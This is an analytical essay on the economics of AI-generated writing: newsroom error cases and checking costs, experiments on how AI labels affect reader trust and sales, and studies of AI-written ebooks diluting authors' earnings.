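In November 2022 the technology site CNET began testing an AI tool that drafted short explainers on personal finance. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts before publishing them. After critics found errors in one story, CNET audited all 77, corrected 41 and paused the tool. Its editor-in-chief said that a "small number" needed substantial correction, while others had faults such as transposed numbers or incomplete company names. If a small number means at least two, at least 2.6% of the stories had a substantial error after editing. Models have improved a lot since then, but people's ability to spot mistakes in a fluent draft has probably changed much less.

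In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer carried a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. A freelancer had used AI to produce it for King Features, a Hearst syndication company. Looking up the titles would have taken a few minutes, but the Sun-Times admitted that its editorial team had not reviewed the section. It removed the list from its digital edition and tightened its rules for bought-in material, and King Features stopped working with the freelancer.

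The technology site Ars Technica retracted an article in February 2026 because it attributed AI-generated quotations to a software engineer who had not said them. The reporter, Benj Edwards, had tried to extract exact quotations from the engineer's blog post with a tool. When the tool refused because the post described harassment, Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and ended up with paraphrases in his notes. He said he was ill at the time and failed to compare them with the original. The site fired him and rewrote its AI rules. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) calls the case an apparently isolated incident.

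In September 2026 Science magazine removed an article after learning that its author had impersonated Caroline Williams, an established freelance journalist, and had seemingly written it with AI. Williams, who has seen the first draft, called it "dry, clunky and badly written" and said it had needed several rounds of editing. The magazine found no specific errors in the text, but two of the quotations had already appeared in other writers' stories. Science is trying to recover the £1,000 fee.

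The measurable costs (a fee, an audit and some hours of corrections) are modest. The damage to the publishers' reputations may be larger, but Tobitt gives no figure for it. We also cannot estimate p from a list of failures, because it leaves out the articles that ran without trouble and the errors that nobody noticed.

The four cases show two problems with checking. At the Sun-Times and Ars Technica, a cheap check would have caught the error, but nobody did it. At CNET and Science, editors worked on the text and missed what was wrong with it. A publisher can solve the first problem by enforcing its own rules, at little extra cost per article. The second may require a different kind of check. The Ottawa Citizen, which had published an opinion writer who seems not to exist, now requires new opinion contributors to meet a staff journalist in person and pose for a photograph. This raises the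 cost of publishing honest newcomers too.

### How long people spend checking

Newsrooms report the time they save more readily than the time they spend checking. Cleveland's reporters gained a day a week, but the rewrite desk needs its own editor. The newsroom therefore gains time only if more than five reporters each save a day, or if the rewrite editor also takes over work from other editors. In February 2026 Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, told CJR that no AI error had reached publication, but the desk had been running for only about six weeks.

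Checking is probably quick when the reporter gathered the facts, because they will notice errors in the draft. An editor who has never seen the source must look up each claim. If a 500-word report contains 20 claims and each takes three minutes to find in a court file, the check takes an hour.

Even reporters who know the material can miss an error. McClatchy has a tool that rewrites its journalists' stories for different audiences. In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee used it for an article about sexual assault allegations against a congressman, and one sentence merged the experiences of different women. The reporters behind the original story had reviewed the new version before publication, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026), which suggests that the tool gave them an extra task. A McClatchy executive said that the journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor changed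 the line because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses it referred to. On either account, each detail could have been accurate but attached to the wrong person, and a reader who remembers the details may not notice that.

A Reuters Institute survey of 1,004 British journalists in late 2024 offers some support for the idea that checking reduces the time AI saves. Press Gazette reports that 59% of those who used AI every day thought they spent too much time on low-level tasks, compared with 37% of those who never used it. Neil Thurman, one of the survey's researchers, said AI may add chores such as checking its output. Non-users were also the most satisfied with the time they had for complex and creative work, according to LMU Munich. But journalists with a lot of tedious work have more reason to try AI, and the survey didn't measure how long checking takes.

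Publishers also choose how much checking to pay for. At the pace Waugh found at Quartz, each article gets about nine minutes for both writing and checking. A Fortune reporter who writes with AI returns to the original documents and asks companies for comment, but he admits that this is less thorough than magazine fact-checking, according to Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?*. TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* describes a Business Insider pilot that began with short generated items, such as lottery jackpots, overseen by human editors. An editor can confirm the size of a jackpot in seconds, so V is tiny for such items.

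### Automated checks

A model can check a draft for a few cents, so V would fall close to zero if publishers could rely on the result. The usual method is to split the draft into claims, find the passage in the source that should support each one, and have a model judge whether it does. The system then corrects the unsupported claims, blocks the article, or sends it to a person.

A second check helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose one draft in ten contains a serious error and a check misses a fifth of them. After one check, 2% of the articles still have a serious error. A second check that also misses a fifth will reduce this to 0.4% if its misses are unrelated to those of the first. If both checks rely on the same faulty transcript, the second may catch nothing, leaving the figure at 2%. The Croatian obituary with the wrong day of death passed its automated check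 for a similar reason.

There is little evidence on how many errors such checks catch in working newsrooms. Redazione Zero's published corrections include only errors that someone found and the publisher accepted, so they don't give a rate. The Daily Beast tried AI for 150-word news summaries, and Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error got through despite the site's guardrails. This doesn't give a rate either, because the number of summaries is unknown.

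Software may reduce legal costs too. Willix (2026), in *News UK calls investment in AI legal clearance platform*, reports that News UK, which owns The Times and The Sun, has invested in ClearDraft, an AI service for legal clearance. Newspapers already pay lawyers to read risky stories before publication, whoever wrote them. A cheaper legal check would therefore lower the cost of both human-written and generated stories, and would favour generated ones only if they needed more legal reading.

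### A court report

This example uses invented numbers for a routine report of a sentencing hearing. A model writes it from the court's documents for $0.10, and an editor spends an hour checking it, which costs $60. Serious errors, such as a wrong name or a wrong verdict, survive in 2% of the reports and cost $20,000 each on average. The expected cost of a report is

$0.10 + $60 + 0.02 × $20,000 = $460.10

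A reporter takes two hours to write the same report, which costs $120. One in a thousand of the reporter's articles contains a serious error, adding $20, so the human version costs $140. To match that, the machine's p has to fall to

($140 − $60.10) / $20,000 ≈ 0.4%

Changing the check shows which term matters most:

| Version of the report | Checking cost | p | Expected loss from errors | Total |
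| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by a reporter | In the $120 | 0.1% | $20 | $140.00 |
| Generated, one-hour check | $60 | 2% | $400 | $460.10 |
| Generated, equally good check for nothing | $0 | 2% | $400 | $400.10 |
| Generated, better one-hour check | $60 | 0.4% | $80 | $140.10 |
| Generated, two-hour check | $120 | 0.1% | $20 | $140.10 |
| Generated, one-hour check, as accurate as the reporter | $60 | 0.1% | $20 | $80.10 |

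In this example, the errors the editor misses cancel the saving, not the hour spent checking. Those errors would make the generated report cost far more than the human one even if the check were free. If the hour's check made the generated report as accurate as the reporter's, the publisher would save $60 a report. A two-hour check that achieved the same accuracy would use up that saving.

The newspaper audit suggests that 2% may be too pessimistic. Russell and colleagues found a false claim in 5% of human-labelled articles and 41% of flagged ones. If a reporter makes serious errors in 0.1% of articles, that is one in 50 of the articles with a false claim. The same proportion for flagged articles gives 0.82%. If unchecked drafts have roughly that rate of serious errors, a one-hour check would have to catch only about half of them to reach 0.4%. But court reports may well be worse than the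 average article, since a small slip about a charge or a verdict can do great harm.

The result also depends on the genre. With p at 2% for the machine and 0.1% for the reporter, the generated version is cheaper whenever a serious error costs less than about $3,150. An error in a school football report costs far less than that, and few editors would spend an hour checking one. Responsibility for errors can therefore delay automation in court reporting but hardly affects sports reporting. The delay will shrink if automated checks begin to catch errors that editors miss.

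### Evidence that would settle it

A publisher could run the comparison directly by assigning hearings at random to a reporter or to a model with an editor, recording the minutes each report takes, and having someone who doesn't know how each was produced check the reports against the court record. Doing this within one newsroom would avoid comparing well-edited papers with badly edited ones.

Serious errors are rare, so the trial would have to be large. If n reports in a row contain none, the publisher can be about 95% confident that p is below 3/n. The publisher would need 750 reports without a serious error to show that p is under 0.4%, or 75 working days at ten reports a day. It would need 3,000 to show that p is as low as the reporter's 0.1%.

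Planting errors in drafts would be a faster way to measure how many errors checking catches. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) uses a similar method to test how well models find errors. It takes mistakes from newspapers' published corrections and, because there are too few of these, adds artificial ones modelled on them. A trial of generated court reports would also need the mistakes that models tend to make, such as writing an allegation as a fact, because an editor who is good at finding misspelt names may be bad at finding those.

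L is harder to estimate, because one lawsuit can cost more than thousands of corrections and a newsroom may go years without one. Insurers see claims from many publishers, so if they charged different premiums for generated and human-written court reports, the difference would roughly indicate the likely extra cost of errors in the generated ones.

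## Whether readers turn away when they know

Even accurate AI-generated articles can lose a publisher money if readers leave. Most people say they are uncomfortable with generated news. If they avoid articles labeled as AI-generated, those articles will earn less, and humans will keep writing the genres where the label reduces earnings most. If they read them anyway, the preference for human authors will keep fewer genres from being automated than you would expect from surveys.

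### What people tell pollsters

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) is based on a survey in nine countries, including Argentina, Japan, Britain and the United States. YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each country between mid-August and late September, according to fg-zettelkasten's research notes on the report, also titled *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). The 2025 figures below come from Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025), which covered six of the nine countries.

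| How the news is made | Comfortable, 2025 | Comfortable, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entirely by AI | 12% | 12% |
| Mostly by AI, with human oversight | 21% | 19% |
| Entirely by people | 62% | 67% |

The researchers disregard differences of two points or less, so comfort with generated news has not measurably changed. Weekly use of AI tools in the six countries rose from 34% to 51% over the same year, but familiarity with the tools has evidently not made people keener on newspapers using them. The rise in the bottom row may partly reflect the three added countries.

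Human oversight raises comfort by only seven points. Most readers evidently don't see an editor's review as a substitute for a human writer. They are more comfortable with AI behind the scenes. In the 2025 survey, 55% were comfortable with AI correcting an article's spelling and grammar, and 53% with AI translating it.

Comfort with AI-generated news also varies by subject. In the Reuters Institute's 2024 survey of the same six countries, people who were comfortable with sports news produced mostly by AI outnumbered those who were uncomfortable by five percentage points. For political news, uncomfortable people outnumbered comfortable ones by 33 points. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that discomfort with AI-generated commentary and opinion was especially high in the 2026 survey.

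Publishers don't follow these preferences closely. Readers say they mind AI most in opinion writing, yet in the three national papers the newspaper audit flagged opinion pieces for AI use far more often than news. Readers can hardly turn away over AI use they haven't been told about, so this mismatch doesn't show that their discomfort is insincere.

American surveys also find more dislike than enthusiasm. The Pew Research Center asked people how they would react if they learned that AI was involved in seven things, including a news article, a song and a political speech. Reactions to all seven leaned negative, but many people expressed no view either way (Kennedy 2025, *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*). In another Pew survey, which Russell and colleagues cite, 56% said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew AI had written it.

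People's use of chatbots for news does not necessarily contradict all this. In the six countries, the share using AI to get news rose from 3% in 2024 to 9% in 2026, and across all nine countries 72% of such users trusted the answers, according to *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026). But 9% is less than the 12% who are comfortable with fully generated news, so the two groups could largely overlap. People also use chatbots mainly for speed. 64% of AI users named faster or easier answers as a reason, and only 21% named more reliable ones. AI-written newspaper articles don't offer this advantage, because they take as long to read as those written by people.

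### The same words under different labels

In surveys, people imagine how they would react to AI-written text. Researchers can observe actual reactions by giving everyone the same text and telling a random half that AI wrote it. Any average difference between the halves, beyond chance, must come from the label.

Andreas Graefe and colleagues ran an early experiment on this with software that fills in templates. They gave 986 German speakers short sports and finance articles, some written by journalists and some by software, and varied the stated author independently of the real one. People rated an article more favourably when told a journalist had written it, but when the stated author was the same, they found the software's articles more credible.

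In *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less* (2022), Chiara Longoni and colleagues tested headlines on 4,034 Americans in two experiments. People were less likely to believe a headline attributed to AI, whether it was true or false, so the label did not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found the same pattern in 2024 among 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" lowered its perceived accuracy about a third as much as labelling it "false". Their second experiment suggests this happened because people assumed AI had done everything. When the researchers defined the label as light assistance, the effect largely disappeared. A newspaper that puts the same general label on an AI-generated article and a reporter's article that AI lightly edited will therefore probably lose more trust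 than necessary on the second.

In *"Or they could just not use it?"*, Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon showed 1,483 Americans news articles that AI had actually generated, with or without a label saying so. Those who saw the label trusted the news organisation less, by roughly half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, but did not rate the articles themselves as less accurate or less fair. The drop in trust was concentrated among people who already trusted the news and knew more about how journalism works, who are probably also the most likely to pay for news. Listing the sources behind each article removed most of the drop.

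If one label reduces trust in the whole outlet, it also reduces trust in articles by human reporters, which could matter a great deal for an outlet that publishes thousands of articles a year. The break-even rule would miss this effect because it treats each text separately. But a survey that exposes readers to a label once can't show whether the loss of trust lasts until the next morning or builds up with each label.

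The penalty for fiction is also consistent and fairly small. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans report 16 experiments with 27,491 people. Readers rated creative writing about 6% lower when they learned that AI was involved. The researchers tried several ways of reducing the effect, with little success.

In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin asked 556 people to choose between passages by GPT-4 and passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a French book that retells one trivial incident in 99 ways. The passages carried true labels, swapped labels or none. Labeling a passage as human-written raised its chance of being chosen by 13.7 percentage points. That is enough to reverse a close result, which helps explain why publishers can fear that readers will reject AI text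 even when readers like it in blind tests.

If readers mainly want a human author in certain genres, an AI label should put them off more in those genres. There is little evidence that it does. One experiment found that a text's topic changed how competent people thought its author was, but not how the label affected their view of the content or their willingness to share it. Topic isn't quite the same as genre, though, and hardly any studies have compared labelled texts from different genres, such as a weather report and a memoir.

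### Reading on, paying and changing one's mind

Lower ratings cost a publisher money only if they change what people do, and the few experiments that measure something closer to behaviour find much smaller effects. Gilardi and colleagues had 599 Swiss readers rate articles written by journalists, rewritten by AI or generated entirely by AI. The readers rated all three about equally. When the researchers then revealed AI's role, people in the two AI groups were more willing to continue reading than people given the journalists' articles, perhaps out of curiosity. They were no more willing to read AI-generated news in future, so the novelty might wear off quickly.

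Martin Abel and Reed Johnson tested whether people would pay less for a story they believed AI had written. They had ChatGPT write a short story in the style of the American author Jason Brown and gave the first part to more than 650 people. Half were told that Brown had written it, and half that AI had. Those told it was by AI called the story more predictable and less authentic. Participants could then give up part of their fee, or do some tedious transcription, to read the ending. Both groups gave up about the same amount of money and time. Afterwards, almost 40% said they would have paid less for a story by AI, including people whose own choices had shown no such difference.

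That is the most direct evidence that stated dislike exaggerates the loss. But the sums were small, and someone halfway through a story wants to know how it ends, whereas a shopper who reads "AI-generated" on a cover hasn't started the book and can easily choose another. The label could deter people from starting much more than it deters them from finishing.

Labeling a message as AI-generated seems to have little effect on how persuasive it is. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference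 to how much people changed their minds.

Writers of guest opinion pieces want influence more than a fee. If an executive's article about tariffs persuades as many people with an AI label as without one, the label does little to undermine the article's purpose. The executive's reputation may still suffer. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments, mostly about professional work such as grading and design, and found that people trusted someone less after that person admitted using AI. Trust fell further when a third party revealed the use, so anyone who expects to be found out has a reason to disclose it first.

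### Subscribers to the Süddeutsche Zeitung

The best evidence from outside the laboratory is on a related question, how learning about AI-generated images affects trust in news. Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante, Felix Hagemeister and Ananya Sen ran a field experiment with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German daily. A random group of its readers took a quiz that showed them how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Their concern about misinformation was then 0.3 standard deviations higher than other readers', and their trust in news, including the Süddeutsche itself, was 0.1 standard deviations lower.

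These readers' daily visits to the newspaper then rose by 2.5%. After five months, the share who had kept their subscriptions was 1.1% higher, and the cancellation rate was about a third lower. The researchers argue that people value a reliable source more when they find it harder to judge things for themselves, even if they trust every source a little less than before.

So readers' measured trust can fall even as they read and pay more. From this experiment's survey answers alone, one would have predicted cancellations. But the quiz was about fake images in general, and the newspaper did not tell readers that it generated its own articles. If it had, it might have lost the subscribers it gained, because they presumably stayed for a newspaper they thought was different. A newspaper that keeps its human writers may therefore benefit from other publishers' generated text, which gives it a commercial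 reason to advertise that people write its articles.

### Accusations in book reviews

Shoppers on Amazon see no AI label because Amazon doesn't pass on what authors tell it about their use of AI, so some guess whether AI wrote a book. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored each review for whether the reviewer thought AI had written the book, and 38 reviews (4.4%) reached the threshold. Two of those made no such claim, including one from 2018 that speculated about a ghostwriter.

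| Category | Critical reviews alleging AI |
| --- | --- |
| Generative AI | 35.1% |
| Gardening | 5.7% |
| Computer security | 5.4% |
| AI and semantics | 3.1% |
| Machine theory | 3.0% |
| Motivational self-help | 1.8% |
| Programming languages | 1.0% |
| American history | 0.8% |

The top figure rests on only 37 reviews, and all 13 accusations of AI use among them concern three books. Those books may well contain generated text, but readers also seem more likely to blame AI when they are already thinking about it. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI or machine learning also alleged AI use, compared with 4.4% of those for books on gardening, history and self-help.

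Reviewers are unreliable at detecting AI-generated books. Two reviewers accused books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Of the 36 reviews that alleged AI use, seven gave no evidence. Others gave specific evidence, such as reviews of gardening books that reported photographs of the wrong plants and an author the reviewers believed didn't exist. Such errors are much better evidence than dashes, though they are stronger evidence that a book was carelessly made than that AI generated it.

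Dibia found no sign that the accusations hurt sales. The accused bestsellers had a median category rank of 5.5, compared with 7.0 for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The most accused title, a guide to making money with ChatGPT, averaged 4.1 stars across 4,603 reviews, even though half of its most prominent critical reviews alleged AI use.

This finding is weaker evidence than it seems that readers don't care about AI use. Every book in the sample was already a bestseller, so a title that accusations had sunk would not appear in it. A popular book also has more reviewers, and so more chances that one of them will allege AI use. Most of the reviewers had bought the book before they complained. Those who alleged AI use also complained more than others about thin content and poor presentation, so it is hard to say whether they objected to the AI or to the quality of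 the book.

### Why the penalty seldom bites

Russell and colleagues looked for disclosures of AI use in 200 articles that Pangram had flagged, each from a different newspaper. In 193 of them (96.5%), the author disclosed nothing. The corresponding figure for publishers, 188 (94%), counts newspapers whose websites had no public policy permitting AI. Of these, 186 had no public policy on AI and two banned it. Readers can't tell from a general policy whether a particular article used AI, so the first figure is the better guide to disclosure.

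Failing to disclose AI use is sometimes defensible. The sample included articles that Pangram labelled as mixed, and a reporter who only had a model tidy a few sentences may see nothing to disclose. Other cases are harder to excuse. The audit found signs of AI in advice columns' replies to readers who had written in about personal troubles, and it found an outlet whose reporters appeared to be AI personas. Disclosure is also missing from self-published fiction. According to Dibia, Chakrabarty and colleagues detected substantial AI text in commercially successful novels, none of which disclosed it.

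If labelling an article as AI-generated reduced its revenue by 5%, and publishers labelled only 3.5% of generated articles, the average loss across all generated articles would be 0.175%. A loss that small would have almost no effect on which genres publishers automate, even if readers strongly disliked generated text.

The Reuters Institute's finding that 24% of people had seen an AI label in the past week could be consistent with such a low labelling rate. Someone who reads 50 articles a week, of which 9% are generated and 3.5% of those labelled, has about a 15% chance of seeing at least one label. Labels on pictures and summaries could easily account for the difference.

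Readers are unlikely to find out for themselves that a text is AI-generated. Search Engine Journal's *Pew: Most Americans Want AI Labels, Few Trust Detection* reports that three quarters of Americans say it is extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person made something, but only 12% are confident that they could. Experiments on unlabelled text suggest that this low confidence is justified.

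### The price of honesty

A publisher that labels a text loses a share d of its revenue R. One that stays silent loses nothing unless someone exposes it. If that happens with probability q and costs K in cancelled subscriptions and embarrassment, labelling pays only when

qK > dR

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generated article brings in $20 in revenue, of which $2 is profit. Labelling it reduces revenue by 5%, or $1. One unlabelled article in a thousand is exposed, at a cost of $100.

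| Choice | Cost of the label | Expected cost of exposure | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label the article | $1.00 | $0 | $1.00 |
| Stay silent | $0 | $0.10 | $1.90 |
| Stay silent, with a $900 fine if exposed | $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| The same fine, with exposure ten times as likely | $0 | $10.00 | −$8.00 |

A publisher that labels its generated articles makes half as much profit here as a rival that publishes identical articles without labels. It can stop labelling, stop generating articles, or accept the lower profit. The rival's advantage comes entirely from readers who would object if they knew, so the more strongly readers dislike generated text, the more a publisher gains by hiding it.

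A publisher with a lot to lose has good reason to label AI-generated text or keep human writers. If silence about its use of AI gained the New York Times $1, but exposure would cost it $100,000 in lost subscriptions, silence would stop being profitable once the chance of exposure passed one in 100,000. An anonymous site has less to lose and can take the risk, much as it can with defamation.

### Labels, shops and certificates

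If every publisher complies, a mandatory label removes the honest publisher's disadvantage. The penalty itself may also be small in a genre where every text carries the same label. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb host profiles and found that, when people thought the set mixed AI-written and human-written profiles, they distrusted the ones they believed were AI-written. When they believed AI had written all the profiles, they trusted them about as much as human-written ones.

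When most publishers label their generated articles but some don't, readers will assume that an unlabelled article is human work, so a publisher gains more by leaving the label off. Enforcement therefore matters more than the size of the fine. The European Union can already impose fines far above $900, but it has to find the offenders first, and a detector's flag is weak evidence that any one article was generated. The European labelling duty also exempts text that a human has reviewed, so many generated articles would remain unlabelled even with perfect compliance.

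Online shops are in a better position to act. Amazon already collects authors' declarations of AI use and could show them to buyers now. But authors currently make these declarations because doing so doesn't lose them readers. If buyers could see the declarations, some authors would stop making them, and the shop would have to check manuscripts itself. Dibia suggests using reviews instead, but only where several reviewers independently accuse the same book and cite concrete evidence. In the sample, that rule would have identified four books and excluded the isolated accusations. It would miss any generated book good enough to avoid suspicion.

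Certificates of human authorship reverse the incentive against disclosure, since people who wrote their own text benefit from saying so. They don't require anyone to admit to using AI-generated text, but they still rely mainly on the author's word.

The experiments suggest that newspapers could disclose their use of AI with less risk of putting readers off if they said exactly what the AI did and listed the sources. Russell and colleagues propose that editors also ask outside contributors to state how they used AI, and that reporters keep a record of their own use.

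### An experiment Amazon could run

To measure how much disclosing AI use reduces sales, Amazon could show authors' existing declarations to a random half of shoppers for a few weeks, before authors had time to change what they declare. Both halves would see the same books, prices and reviews, and Amazon would compare what they actually bought.

Amazon is large enough that the test would be easy. Suppose 4% of people who open a book's page buy it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 3.8%, which is a 5% loss of sales, Amazon would need about 150,000 page visits in each half of the test. It could repeat the comparison separately for romance, cookbooks, memoirs and travel guides.

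A newspaper could do something similar with generated articles that it has no legal duty to label, by showing the labels to some subscribers throughout and never to others. If 95% normally renew, about 8,300 people in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 94%. The trial should last at least until everyone's next renewal, because readers who tolerate one labelled article may tire of them after seeing many.

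Differences between genres in how much AI labels reduce sales would matter more than the average reduction. If labels sharply cut sales of memoirs and romance but not of cookbooks, readers' preference for human authors would explain part of the order in which genres are automated. If sales fell 5% in every genre, that preference might slow automation but couldn't explain the order. If labels didn't reduce romance sales, the low share of generated text in romance would need another explanation.

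## Whether generated text replaces human writers or adds to their output

A high share of generated text in a genre doesn't show that machines have replaced its human writers. If people keep publishing 100 travel guides a year and machines add 900, 90% of the guides are generated, but the human writers haven't necessarily lost readers or work.

Generated text replaces human writing if people write less than they would have without it, and adds to human output if they write just as much. A third possibility is dilution, in which people write as much as before but each work earns less, because the number of works grows faster than the money spent on them. Researchers can't observe what people would have written and earned without language models, so they compare earlier years with later ones, or kinds of writing that AI affected a lot with kinds it hardly affected.

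### Who wrote the extra ebooks

Reimers and Waldfogel give the number of new Amazon ebooks each year and the share with detected AI text. Multiplying the two gives a rough count of ebooks with detected AI text, and subtracting that from the total gives a rough count of those without it.

| Year | New ebooks | With AI text | Without AI text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 1.29 million | Almost none | 1.29 million |
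| 2023 | 1.76 million | 0.41 million | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 0.62 million | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 1.62 million | 1.45 million |

The number of books without AI text stayed fairly steady while the total more than doubled, so most of the growth came from books with AI text, including those by people like Bill Johns, who has 445 books for sale on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT. Some of his books have never sold a copy, according to Krass in *AI-Assisted Writing*. Few of them can have replaced a book that somebody else would have written.

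Reimers and Waldfogel also followed established authors, those who had published their first book between 2010 and 2022, in their eight narrow categories. After adjusting for how output changes over a career, they found that these authors' output held level until mid-2023 and rose from 2024. The count includes books written with AI, which made up about a tenth of these authors' releases, so part of the rise may be generated text. Still, the results rule out a large exodus of established authors from these categories.

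People read the AI books much less. Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for them, so they counted reader ratings and adjusted for how long each book had been on sale. Books with AI text had 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. Much of the gap comes from differences between authors who use AI and those who don't. In the eight narrow categories, books from 2025 with AI text had 78% fewer ratings than those without, but the gap was only about 29% between books by the same author.

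Readers still gained a little from the extra choice. Economists measure such gains as consumer surplus, the value that buyers get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Reimers and Waldfogel calculated it for each year's new books, first with the AI books and then without them, using a standard model of how people choose between products:

surplus is proportional to ln(1 + D^(1 − σ))

D adds up the appeal of all the available books. The parameter σ lies between 0 and 1, and a high value means that readers treat books as close substitutes. With σ at 0.443, a value from the researchers' earlier work, the AI books raised surplus by 0.44% in 2023, 3.26% in 2024 and 7.23% in 2025. With other values of σ, the 2025 gain ranged from 3.2% to 9.8%. The influx brought no measurable improvement in the 200 most-used new books in each category and month, so the gain came from books of middling popularity.

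The same model implies a loss for human authors. Suppose people would have read 100 copies of human-written books if no AI books had existed. Working backwards from the 7.23% gain, they read about 107 copies when AI books are available, roughly 12.6 with AI text and 94.6 without. About 7 of the 12.6 are extra reading, and the rest replace human-written books, whose readership falls by about 5%. At the other two values of σ, the loss is about 3% or 9%. These losses are based on an assumption about how readers choose, not on sales records, but they show that readers can gain from AI books while other authors lose.

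### What the sales records show

Chakrabarty and colleagues had sales records from one of the five largest publishers. They studied 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, about 60% of which were romances of some kind. The table covers pre-orders and the first 90 days of sales.

| Share of the book detected as AI | Titles | Copies sold | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
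| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

A novel in the bottom row earned about half as much, on average, as one in the top row. Novels with more than 50% AI text, a cutoff closer to the usual meaning of generated text, made up 15.0% of titles and 7.9% of copies sold. But novels with more than 25% AI text went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about a fifth of the sample's sales by the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one brought in $643,000 from 80,431 copies in its first year.

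Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that these novels dilute what other authors earn. In the American copyright case *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Judge Chhabria thought that such dilution could decide whether AI companies may train on copyrighted books without permission, but the authors suing Meta had produced no evidence of it.

### Testing the dilution claim

The most striking numbers in the study are its weakest evidence, because the sample contains no book released before January 2023 and so starts almost empty. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the sample's catalogue of released novels became 38.3 times as large. It would have grown 13-fold over those 13 quarters even if authors had released the same number of novels every quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, 19.2 times as many novels sold at least one copy as in the first quarter of 2023, but together they brought in only 8.9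 times as much money.

Revenue per selling book would have fallen even if nothing in the market had changed. Suppose, hypothetically, that authors release 100 novels every quarter, and each earns $900 in its first quarter and $10 in every later one.

| Quarter | Novels on sale | Revenue | Revenue per novel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 100 | $90,000 | $900 |
| 13th | 1,300 | $102,000 | $78 |

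Revenue per novel falls by 91% here, although no author earns less than before. The growth figures, 19.2-fold and 8.9-fold, imply a smaller fall of about 54%, so they can't show that AI caused any dilution.

Comparing cohorts avoids this problem because it gives every novel the same launch period. In seven of eight genres, novels without AI text released in 2025 earned less per selling book than those released in 2023. Adding poorly selling AI books to the catalogue can't explain this drop, because the comparison excludes them.

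AI text arrived last in the eighth genre, which combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror. Average revenue for novels without AI text rose by 35% in that genre. A general slump in ebook spending should have hurt it too, so the exception supports the dilution explanation. But it is only one genre, and fantasy may simply have been in fashion.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that novels without AI text hold 63% of the top 25 places in genres where AI text is common, compared with 88% where it is rarest. This is partly because each AI novel that enters a top 25 list pushes another book out. A result involving Kindle Unlimited, where authors share a fund, is more telling. In the genres with the most subscription titles, the lead of novels without AI text over AI novels was smaller by 8.5 percentage points of sales. This is consistent with dilution, but the comparison rests on a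 handful of genres that differ in other ways.

Two things still prevent a confident conclusion. Revenue per book rose for the 2024 releases before it fell in 2025, even though AI text was spreading in both years, so something else must also affect revenue. The group of novels without AI text may also have changed, because a novel leaves it if the detector flags a single passage. If some popular authors began using a model to polish a chapter, the average for the remaining novels would fall even if no author lost sales. Following the same authors from 2023 to 2025, and counting only those who never used AI, would settle this.

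### How output can rise while earnings fall

The two studies are compatible, because authors can release more books while each book earns less. Reimers and Waldfogel found rising output among established authors, and Chakrabarty and colleagues found it among authors who kept using AI. Of those 385 authors, 287 released more novels a month than before they started using it. If a novelist's earnings fell from $4,000 to $3,000 a book, she might write three books a year instead of two to make up the difference. Reimers and Waldfogel would count that as a rise in output, and Chakrabarty and colleagues as a 25% fall in revenue per book.

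Authors may also be slow to react to lower earnings. A novel published in 2025 may have taken two years to write, and many self-published authors never depended on the income. If earnings stay low, some authors will probably stop writing, and generated text will then replace their work instead of only diluting the market.

The studies do seem to disagree on another point. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the use of a typical human-written book hardly changed between 2020 and 2025, although dilution should have reduced it. One possible reason is that they averaged the logarithm of each book's ratings, which reflects the typical book. Average revenue depends heavily on a few best-sellers, so it can fall sharply even if only the top authors earn less. The samples also differ, since one covers all 30 categories of ebook and the other only fiction that sold at least occasionally. Prices may also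 have fallen, which would reduce revenue without reducing ratings.

Neither study measures how much authors earn. Chakrabarty and colleagues multiplied the number of copies by the retail price without subtracting Amazon's commission, and their records don't separate purchases from subscription reading.

### Freelance copywriting and translation

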